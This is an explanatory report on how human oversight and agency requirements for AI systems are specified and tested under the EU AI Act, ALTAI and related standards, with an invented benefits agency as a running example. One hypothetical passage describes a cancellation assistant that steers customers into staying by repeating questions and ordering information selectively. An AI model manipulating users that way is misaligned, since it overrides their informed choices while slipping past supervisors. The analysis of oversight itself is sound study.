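# Human agency and oversight as quality requirements for AI systems: how they are specified, built, tested and monitored

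## What agency, oversight, diversity and fairness mean as requirements

Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed decisions when they use an AI system or when its output affects them. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce harm. Ethics guidelines ask for both, usually together with diversity (the system should work for people of different ages, abilities and backgrounds) and fairness (it should not treat some of them worse without good reason). The EU's AI Act and several technical standards now contain versions of these requirements, but they rarely give engineers a numerical target. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that someone who knows oversight matters still does not know what form it should take, who should carry it out, or at which stage.

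### Functions, qualities and fit criteria

Software engineers separate what a system must do from how well it must do it. For a public library's website, "A reader can renew a loan online" is a functional requirement, which a tester can check by renewing a loan. "Renewing a loan is quick and easy" is a quality requirement, also called a non-functional requirement. Two testers can watch the same renewal and disagree about whether it was quick, so the requirement needs a fit criterion, a measurable condition for judging whether the website meets it. For speed, the criterion might be that at least 95% of renewals finish within two seconds when 500 readers are logged in.

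Ease takes more work to measure because a stopwatch cannot record it, so the library has to test it with people. The criterion is that of 20 readers new to the site, five of whom rely on screen-reading software, at least 18 renew a loan without help. A fit criterion still rests on a judgement about what is good enough, and someone could argue for 19 readers or a harder task, but the library makes that judgement before the test, when others can see it and object.

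Agency, oversight, diversity and fairness resemble ease of use far more than speed. Demands for oversight also tend to mix functional requirements, such as letting staff overrule an AI system's recommendation, with quality requirements, such as staff overruling it when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. The second kind is much harder to show. In *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues (2020) wanted developers to handle such qualities like any other software requirement, by analysing them, writing acceptance criteria, deciding which ones a machine can check and which need a person, and continuing to test. They were more confident about robustness, where automatic techniques already existed, than about oversight, where they thought testing methods needed further work.

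### Seven requirements and a list of questions

Much European work on these qualities starts from the ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The European Commission had brought together the group's 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. The group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

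In the summary that accompanies the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the first requirement is that AI systems should "empower human beings, allowing them to make informed decisions", and have "proper oversight mechanisms". The fifth covers avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involving the people concerned throughout a system's life. Words like "empower" and "proper" are hard for engineers to turn into specifications.

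The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had attached a trial list of questions to the guidelines, and over 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot. In July 2020 the group published a revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), which responded to the feedback with a shorter list and fewer adjectives open to interpretation. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63 questions, and *E-LENS* (2025) notes that most of them can be answered with a simple yes or no.

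*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reproduces a sample of the experts' questions. Under human agency and oversight, the experts asked whether the developer had provided "a 'Stop' button or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". Under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, they asked about "a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias".

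A no to either question identifies a gap that somebody should close, but a yes rules out few problems. One organisation may have a stop button that any operator can press and that staff rehearse using every month, while another has a menu item that only the administrator can reach, and only during office hours. Both would answer yes. An organisation with a forty-page bias strategy would also answer yes, even if its system makes more mistakes about disabled people than about everyone else. The AI Act includes a stop function among its oversight provisions, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) it leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and what follows if the halt comes too late.

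Combining the answers into scores adds little information. ALTAI's web version draws a spider diagram with a score for each requirement, but Radclyffe and colleagues found that users cannot see how much each answer contributes to the score. The tool also ignores risk, so it holds a program that allocates aeroplane seats to the same standard as one that flies the aeroplane, and it relies on developers to assess their own systems. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports an ALTAI assessment of its own system. Human agency and oversight received one of the two weaker scores, but the tool generated no recommendations for it.

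In the experts' defence, they offered ALTAI as a basis for self-evaluation and invited organisations to add or drop questions to suit their sector. Radclyffe and colleagues credit it with moving the discussion from principles to procedures. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) still build their ethics training on its seven headings. They acknowledge that people may mistake a completed checklist for compliance, so they have groups argue over the questions and then choose and justify concrete measures. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise offers its new oversight checklist as an aid to reflection and finding gaps, and says it is not a formal compliance test. Such lists are useful for reminding a team what to think about. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, with checklists at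 the simple end and resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works at the other.

### Agency and oversight

The guidelines' first requirement combines agency and oversight, which Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, call "not interchangeable". They understand agency as the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, and oversight as one way to support it, in which people supervise an AI system's work and step in. Even under supervision, an AI system can limit agency by deceiving or manipulating its users, because the supervisor may not notice or may not be responsible for checking.

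An AI system can be closely overseen by most standards and still undermine its users' agency. Suppose a phone company lets an AI assistant handle cancellations, and supervisors read every conversation, correct wrong prices and take over when a customer gets upset. The company has also set the assistant up to keep customers, so it asks four times whether they are sure and mentions the cancellation fee early but the exemptions late. Everything it says is true, and the supervisors' instructions cover only errors and complaints, so they let this pass and people who wanted to leave end up staying. Hiring more supervisors wouldn't help, but a separate requirement might, such as one on the share of customers who set out to cancel and succeed at the first attempt. Agency without oversight is also common. Nobody monitors a spell-checker at work, for example, and its users remain free to ignore it.

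AI systems can also reduce the agency of people who never use them. Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, distinguish people who initiate interactions with a digital system or react to it from people in a passive role, who are affected by its decisions, such as a loan applicant whose bank uses AI. The applicant needs to understand the decision and have some way to question it, which options on the loan officer's screen do not provide. When Prégent and Grinbaum collected practical measures for ALTAI's first requirement, they accordingly separated oversight from human autonomy and agency.

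*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight from a 2025 seminar spanning computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Under this definition, oversight is a deliberate activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work may be spread across several people, levels or organisations. Its effectiveness depends on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

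This excludes much of what is called oversight. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the task and trained the person, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd result is not an overseer. To intervene, a person must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of human control" for cases where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

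They also grade effective oversight by how much people must do. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the overseer to find wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, overseers correct wrong outputs and trust right ones well enough that people and system together outperform either alone.

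Judging oversight by harm is demanding, because an organisation has to work out how much harm would have occurred without the overseers and decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

### Measures and what they stand in for

An invented benefits agency makes the difficulty concrete. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each application, and caseworkers act as its overseers.

| The invented agency, each month | Number |
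|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 |
| Recommended grants, all correct | 8,000 |
| Recommended refusals | 2,000 |
| Correct recommended refusals | 1,900 |
| Wrong recommended refusals | 100 |
| Caseworkers, who review every recommended refusal | 12 |

A recommended refusal is wrong if the applicant qualifies for the benefit. One in twenty is wrong, so about eight of the roughly 167 that each caseworker reviews in a month are wrong. A real agency would not know the figure of 100 and would have to estimate it, for example by having experienced staff decide a sample of cases afresh.

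The agency wants to know whether its oversight works. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that overseers change or reject, because the software already logs it. It would serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Suppose that in March the caseworkers override 100 recommended refusals, exactly the 100 that are wrong. In April they override 100 correct refusals and let every wrong one through. The override rate is 5% in both months, although the overrides fixed every wrong refusal in March and only added errors in April.

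Autili and colleagues describe construct validity as how accurately measurements reflect the concepts behind them. The override rate has very poor construct validity when the agency uses it alone. Measures of diversity can have the same problem. Ahuja and colleagues retell Lundy Braun's history of the spirometer, a device that measures lung function. For over a century, the values it predicted for black people were lower than those for white people, partly because the data came from black men who worked in cotton fields, where lint had damaged their lungs. As a result, black people got very little help from medical insurers for generations. Checking only whether the data included black people would not have revealed that it came from men with damaged lungs.

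Measures of oversight differ in how closely they measure the harm. A function check tests that a feature exists and works. At the agency, a tester opens a recommended refusal, presses the override button, enters a grant and confirms that the payment system receives it. Such checks can be very exact. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires the stop function in applications with high safety needs to take priority over all other functions, stay active until someone resets it, and allow a reset only after explicit confirmation. Testers can automate many of these checks and repeat them after every update. But the agency's override button worked as well in April as in March, so a function check would have shown no difference between the two months.

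A performance measure shows how well people do with the feature. For the agency, the obvious one is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers correct, which was 100% in March and zero in April. It needs to be paired with the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that overseers wrongly change. Otherwise a caseworker who overrode every output would appear flawless while granting benefits to many people who do not qualify. Both rates take more work to measure than a function check, since somebody has to establish the right answer in each case. That may be partly why *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still describes scoring metrics for agency and oversight as not "heavily researched".

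An outcome measure records the harm that remains, here the number of wrong refusals that reach applicants. If the AI system wrongly recommends 100 refusals a month and d is the caseworkers' detection rate, 100 × (1 − d) wrong refusals reach applicants, which is 50 a month when caseworkers catch half. This number can change while the detection rate stays the same. Suppose an update to the system raises the number of wrongly recommended refusals from 100 to 300 a month and caseworkers still catch half. Then 150 people a month lose money they have a right to, up from 50.

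Gaube and colleagues' definition supports using the outcome measure, since they judge oversight by harm. But that measure alone cannot show whether oversight improved, because wrong refusals may fall when the AI system improves, even if the caseworkers are as inattentive as before. A count also gives every wrong refusal equal weight, although severity is half of the definition and losing the benefit hurts a parent without savings far more than someone who starts a job next week.

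The same kinds of measure apply to the applicants' own agency. A function check confirms that every refusal letter gives the reasons and explains how to appeal. A performance measure is the share of refused applicants who, after reading the letter, can say why the agency refused them and what they can do about it. The outcome that matters is how many people with a good case give up. The agency's records don't show this, because they look the same whether someone agrees with the refusal or just decides not to bother appealing.

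## Finding which rules apply and what they demand

The benefits agency has to know which legal duties apply to it before it can turn oversight into engineering requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, those duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, whether the agency is its provider or its deployer, and when the system came into use. Technical standards come next because they specify what the Act leaves vague.

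### Whether the system is high-risk

The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of such products. This applies only if the product is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

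The agency's system falls under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* uses applications for public benefits to explain why the rules exist. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

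Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares a human assessment. The agency's supplier probably could not rely on this exemption by saying that its system only prepares the caseworkers' decisions, since a recommendation to refuse directly influences those decisions. A system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their finances, also stays high-risk whatever its task.

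The provider makes this assessment itself, and no authority checks it before launch. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap because a provider may justify the exemption by citing a person who reviews the output, although that person may rely on the output too much. Once exempt, the system no longer has to meet the article meant to counter over-reliance. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), simplified the registration of exempt systems, but providers must still document their reasons and authorities may ask to see them. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification. They cover the role of human oversight, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

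### Provider or deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the agency buys its system from a software company that sells it under its own name, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency pays a contractor to build a system and then runs it under the agency's name, the agency is both and has the duties of each.

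A deployer can also become a provider by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a high-risk purpose. An agency might do this without noticing, for example by setting up a general document assistant to recommend refusals. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must help the new one with technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a team should check for that clause before repurposing a system.

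Suppose the agency bought its system from a software company. Article 14 then binds the company, and Article 26 binds the agency.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A tester can check whether overseers have any means of watching the system and intervening, but the paragraph sets no threshold for "effectively".

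Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Like Gaube and colleagues' definition, this favours measuring outcomes, but "minimise" sets no point at which the company may stop reducing risk.

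Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as an override button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of certain cases. An auditor can easily check whether the company has listed its measures and said who is responsible for each, but needs judgement to decide whether the measures are commensurate.

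Paragraph 4, the most detailed, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4): overseers must be able to | What a tester can check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The manual gives error rates, and alerts reach the overseer's screen | When someone understands "properly" and monitors "duly" |
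| (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Training and screens mention the tendency | Whether the awareness lasts, and whether it changes any decision |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | Overseers explain sample outputs and an expert marks their answers | What share of correct answers is enough |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The override works for every type of case | Whether overseers really feel free to use it |
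| (e) intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | The stop works, and how long it takes | What a "safe state" is |

The agency would have to work out what happens after someone presses the stop button, even though the button looks like the easiest of the five to test. Caseworkers normally review only a fifth of the applications and could not decide them all by hand, so applicants would wait for money they need. A safe state for this system therefore has to include a plan for handling the applications, and no test of the button would reveal that need.

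The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, so the maker of a simple scoring tool doesn't have to build the controls that a surgical robot needs. It also lets a provider argue that a weak version of an ability is enough for its product, and the article sets no minimum.

The paragraph requires the provider to *enable* overseers to do these things. In April, the agency's caseworkers could override the wrong refusals but overrode none of them. Someone reading that verb literally might conclude that the software company had met its obligation.

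Article 14's only numerical requirement, in paragraph 5, applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

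A log can show that two people confirmed a match before anyone acted on it, but not that they did so separately. Suppose each checker alone catches half of all false matches. If they judge independently, a quarter of false matches get past both (0.5 × 0.5). If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, half get past both.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The agency must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It can organise its own staff and resources as it chooses to carry out the provider's oversight measures. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

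The agency must also monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, inform its workers before it introduces the system, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. As a public body, it must also register its use. Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must cover how it will carry out oversight.

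Many of these duties are easy to verify, since an auditor can ask for names, dates, notices and six months of logs. The word "necessary" makes others difficult to verify. An auditor can partly test the authority to override by checking whether a caseworker can change a recommended refusal without a manager's approval. Support is harder to test. Each caseworker reviews roughly eight recommended refusals per working day, and Article 26 doesn't specify a caseload, minimum time per case or length of training that would show whether the support is sufficient.

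The training duty is easy to underestimate because the 2026 amendment softened Article 4, on AI literacy, but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, who now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy without having to guarantee any particular level for any individual. An agency that offers its caseworkers a general online course may therefore satisfy Article 4 and still assign oversight to people who lack the necessary competence. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. These guidelines may eventually make "necessary" more concrete.

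### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Sources give different dates for when lawmakers adopted it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the final act to 8 July. The act was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

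A system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the software company sold one copy in time, later copies of the unchanged design are also exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the agency's system was in service by November 2027 and its design stays the same, the agency has until August 2030 to comply. A significant redesign in 2028 would make the duties apply sooner, and it could be hard to settle whether retraining the model counts as one.

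Teams working on regulated products also don't yet know which of the Act's requirements will apply to them in full. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

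The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. That seems right for oversight, because providers and deployers of Annex III systems have sixteen more months to comply but will still have to interpret the same words.

### What a standard can settle

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requests the standard, and one or more of the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develop it. The Commission then reviews the result and decides whether to cite it. It described this process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

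In its request for the AI standards, the European Commission states that a high-risk system which conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. An authority that thinks the system's oversight is inadequate then has to show why. A provider may demonstrate compliance in another way, but then it has to defend its own reading of "effectively". The presumption matters particularly for benefits systems, because their providers assess conformity themselves and an authority may not examine them closely until years later.

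The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers quality management systems for AI providers, in July 2026. EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it, according to Digital Policy Alert. It supports Article 17, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), so a provider who follows it gains no presumption of conformity with the human oversight requirements.

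The standard that could provide one is the draft prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN (2026) published it on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October, and no later step had become public by early December. For providers to have the standard when the Annex III rules begin, the drafters must address the comments, the standards bodies must approve a final text, and the Commission must review and cite it, all within a year. Until then, a supplier who advertises compliance with prEN 18229-3 is claiming compliance with a draft that may change and has no legal force.

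Even the finished standard will help the agency less than its supplier. According to its scope summary, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on oversight, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption covers Articles 9 to 15, but the agency's duties as a deployer are in Article 26.

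How the standards are developed has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN also charges at least €105.20 for access to the oversight draft, a document that could come to determine how much protection applicants get.

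International standards have similar titles but a different status. The draft of ISO/IEC 42105 offers organisations of every type guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Guidance contains recommendations, so an auditor has little to pass or fail. Public comment on the draft ended on 16 February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, still offered only the draft in mid-2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 42105*, 2025), and no published version had been found by December.

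ISO/IEC 42105 extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Controllability is a property of the machine, so engineers can examine whether someone outside the system can observe its state, change that state, and take over control or hand it back, and how long a takeover lasts. A system may pass these checks even if its overseers are too busy to look at it. TS 8200 is therefore most useful for the abilities to override and stop in Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and least useful for awareness of automation bias. Neither document creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although a provider can cite them as evidence of careful work.

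### Awareness of automation bias and the meaning of "effective"

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the Act does not require overseers to be free of it. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other cognitive bias.

The legislative history does little to explain the Act's reference to automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained it. A European Parliament opinion also mentioned experiments and called for safe design and training to overcome the bias, but the Act's recitals left this out. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the weak wording may reflect the state of the science. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and interface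 design, but it is still uncertain which causes and remedies matter most in high-risk uses of AI.

Responsibility for automation bias is also hard to assign, because the software company controls the interface and the instructions, while the agency decides how many cases each caseworker gets and whether anyone suffers consequences for careless reviews. If the Act required providers to prevent automation bias, the company would have to answer for the agency's staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the Act's focus on providers to European product safety law and object that this focus misses many of the causes of the bias. They argue that the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include awareness of automation bias, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes.

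They also reject the reading that a provider complies by putting a warning in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, measures against automation bias have to work, and somebody has to assess whether they do. The literal wording supports the opposing reading, because it refers to enabling awareness, which is less than producing it. No court can have settled the question, since the rules do not apply before December 2027.

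If Laux and Ruschemeier are right, an authority would still struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not show bias, since an attentive caseworker can make the same mistake. Proof would normally require a pattern over many decisions or an experiment with the oversight process, which they expect to be too expensive in most legal proceedings. They consider expert testimony more practical. An expert could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias, or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

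Proving automation bias also requires knowing the right answer, which can be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider of hiring software that considers selection fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. A recruiter using the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test. Yet the overseer may reasonably consider it fair, and EU non-discrimination law does not mandate the 80% threshold. If the overseer accepts the result, it is unclear whether automation bias played a part.

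These difficulties are a reason to leave "effective" open. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures fixed in advance for all systems would miss what matters in a particular context, and a numerical threshold would have the same weakness. Suppose the law required the agency to detect 90% of wrongly recommended refusals. If there were 100 of these a month, the agency could comply while 10 people wrongly lost their benefit. If the system got worse, more people would wrongly lose theirs at the same detection rate, and the agency would still comply.

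A strict rule against over-reliance could also lead overseers to reject outputs too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 may already encourage providers to design systems that have this effect. One possible justification is that the legislator would rather tolerate human errors than let machines take over decisions. But unnecessary overrides harm deployers and may harm the people concerned. At the agency, wrongly overriding a recommended refusal costs public money. If caseworkers also began to overturn correct recommendations to grant, applicants would lose money they are entitled to.

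The case against the open wording is that it favours whoever does least. A provider can call a warning label effective, a deployer can rely on the provider's instructions, and an authority has no agreed measure for challenging either of them. As a compromise, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. A standard might include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. They write that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

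The proposal would improve the measures organisations choose, but it would not determine how many missed errors are acceptable. The company and the agency have to decide that themselves and record their reasons. If a dispute comes to expert testimony, a threshold they set and tested beforehand will be far more convincing than an explanation produced afterwards.

Meeting Articles 14 and 26 does not settle whether the agency complies with data protection law either. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated result had decisively determined a later decision that a person formally made. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may still count as automated even when the provider and the deployer have both complied with the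 AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias.

### Two approaches outside the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs systems that federal departments use in administrative decisions, is more concrete. Departments assign each system to one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a human must make the final decision. An auditor can verify who made the final decision much more easily than whether the oversight was effective. But the benefits agency would have passed that check even in April, when its oversight failed.

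The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and sets no thresholds. It recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system, assess and document how they do it, and assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. Unlike Article 14, it also recommends that organisations document the risks and qualities they will not or cannot measure. To follow this recommendation, the benefits agency would have to document that its records don't show how many people with a good case give up without appealing.

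## Writing requirements that can be tested

The AI Act leaves the software company and the agency to work out what "effective" oversight means, so they need requirements of their own that a tester can mark as passed or failed. They can take names for the qualities from ISO/IEC 25059 and a description of a well-written requirement from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, but neither international standard specifies how many wrong refusals caseworkers must catch.

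### A shared list of qualities

A quality model is an organised list of the qualities that software can have. Teams use one to agree on terms and to notice qualities they have overlooked. The general model for software products, ISO/IEC 25010, divides broad qualities such as reliability and security into narrower ones. ISO/IEC 25059 extends it to AI systems. The first edition appeared in June 2023, and CEN adopted it unchanged as a European standard in August 2024, according to ISO (2024). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

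Three of the added qualities matter most for oversight. The table gives their places in the draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025).

| Quality | What it means | Where it sits | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User controllability | How well a user can intervene in the system's working, appropriately and in time | Interaction capability | A caseworker changes a recommended refusal before the letter goes out |
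| Transparency | How well the relevant people receive appropriate information about the system | Interaction capability | Caseworkers know that one in twenty recommended refusals is wrong |
| Intervenability | How well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard | Security | The person running the system suspends all refusals after a faulty update |

User controllability and intervenability sound alike, but an agency can have one without the other. For example, its caseworkers may be able to correct any single case while nobody can stop a faulty update from producing hundreds more errors. Intervenability is also easy to overlook because the model lists it under security, next to confidentiality. A team looking for an emergency stop would probably search under safety, which includes fail-safe behaviour and hazard warnings.

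The product model fits applicants less well because they neither use nor operate the system. Fairness and human control of technology appear only in a note on "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which belongs to a separate model of quality in use. An agency that checked its requirements against the product model alone could therefore find no gaps, even if it had no requirement covering whether applicants can contest a refusal.

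The vote on the second edition ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as a draft that would replace the 2023 edition, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The main changes align it with newer versions of the general models, add a model for AI services, and add environmental sustainability as a quality. None of them concerns oversight, so a team has little reason to wait for the new edition.

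Both editions provide terms and a check for completeness. They contain no thresholds, and a single threshold could hardly suit every product. "In a timely manner" may mean within a fraction of a second for a surgical robot and any time before the evening post goes out for a benefits letter.

### What makes a requirement testable

Engineers commonly use ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 as a guide to wording requirements. Under this standard, each requirement should be necessary, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible and verifiable, among other things. According to ISO, the current edition (ISO, 2018) remains in force after a review that ended in April 2025, and its successor is at the committee-draft stage.

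The requirement "Caseworkers can override a refusal" falls short on several of these criteria. It is ambiguous because "refusal" could mean a recommendation on a screen or a letter that the applicant has already opened. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, wants wording that all intended readers can interpret in only one way. The requirement is also incomplete because it gives no deadline for the override. Adding "and must give a reason" would put two requirements in one sentence, so a failed test would not show which one the system had missed.

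A requirement is verifiable if there is some way to show that the system meets it, which is easier when the requirement states a measurable condition. A requirement can be verifiable without being feasible, or the reverse. The agency could test whether "caseworkers catch every wrong refusal", but it would fail the test almost every month. "Caseworkers exercise meaningful oversight" is feasible, but nobody could prove that they do. Modern Requirements, which sells requirements management software, gives "user-friendly" as an example of wording that is not verifiable. "Effective", "appropriate" and "adequate" have the same problem unless a fit criterion comes with them.

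*Chapter 1* of SWEBOK, a guide to what software engineers should know, treats verifiability as essential for every software requirement. It adds that engineers may be able to verify a quality requirement only for the system as a whole, which can be difficult or costly. For oversight, that system includes the caseworkers as well as the software.

### Deriving requirements from gaps in responsibility

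These rules improve a requirement that a team already has. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose finding oversight requirements by looking for responsibility gaps. These are situations in which nobody can fairly answer for what an AI system did, for instance because the person in charge lacked control or understanding. They developed the method for generative AI software, but the features they examine also exist in the agency's system.

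The analyst first rates as high or low how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, which gives four patterns. Next, the analyst describes the people involved by their authority and how they interact with the system, which gives five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. A table lists a typical gap for each of the 20 combinations of pattern and role. To turn a gap into requirements, the analyst states a goal, splits it into parts, assigns each part to a person or to the system, identifies what could get in the way, and writes a requirement that removes the obstacle.

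Suppose the caseworkers' screen gives reasons for each recommended refusal, but caseworkers can intervene only after the recommendation is finished. Mao and colleagues call this "review and approve". Their table lists a credibility gap for the reviewer, who depends on partial or unreliable evidence from the system. A caseworker might read that an applicant earns too much without seeing that the system had counted a one-off payment as salary. The resulting requirement is that the screen shows the documents behind each reason.

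The table's cells are prompts, and an analyst has to check whether they fit. For example, the cell for systems where people can rarely intervene and see little of the reasoning describes a reviewer who has no authority to modify the results. Mao and colleagues illustrate this cell with a law firm whose AI system suggests contract changes, but the paralegal who reviews the suggestions is allowed to modify them.

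The method's finished requirements are also not testable. At the law firm, the paralegal must verify that each change has "adequate evidence and justification", and a senior lawyer must conduct "periodic audits" of the system's logs. The method specifies who must do what and why, but it leaves "adequate" undefined, so one paralegal may accept a single source and another may want three.

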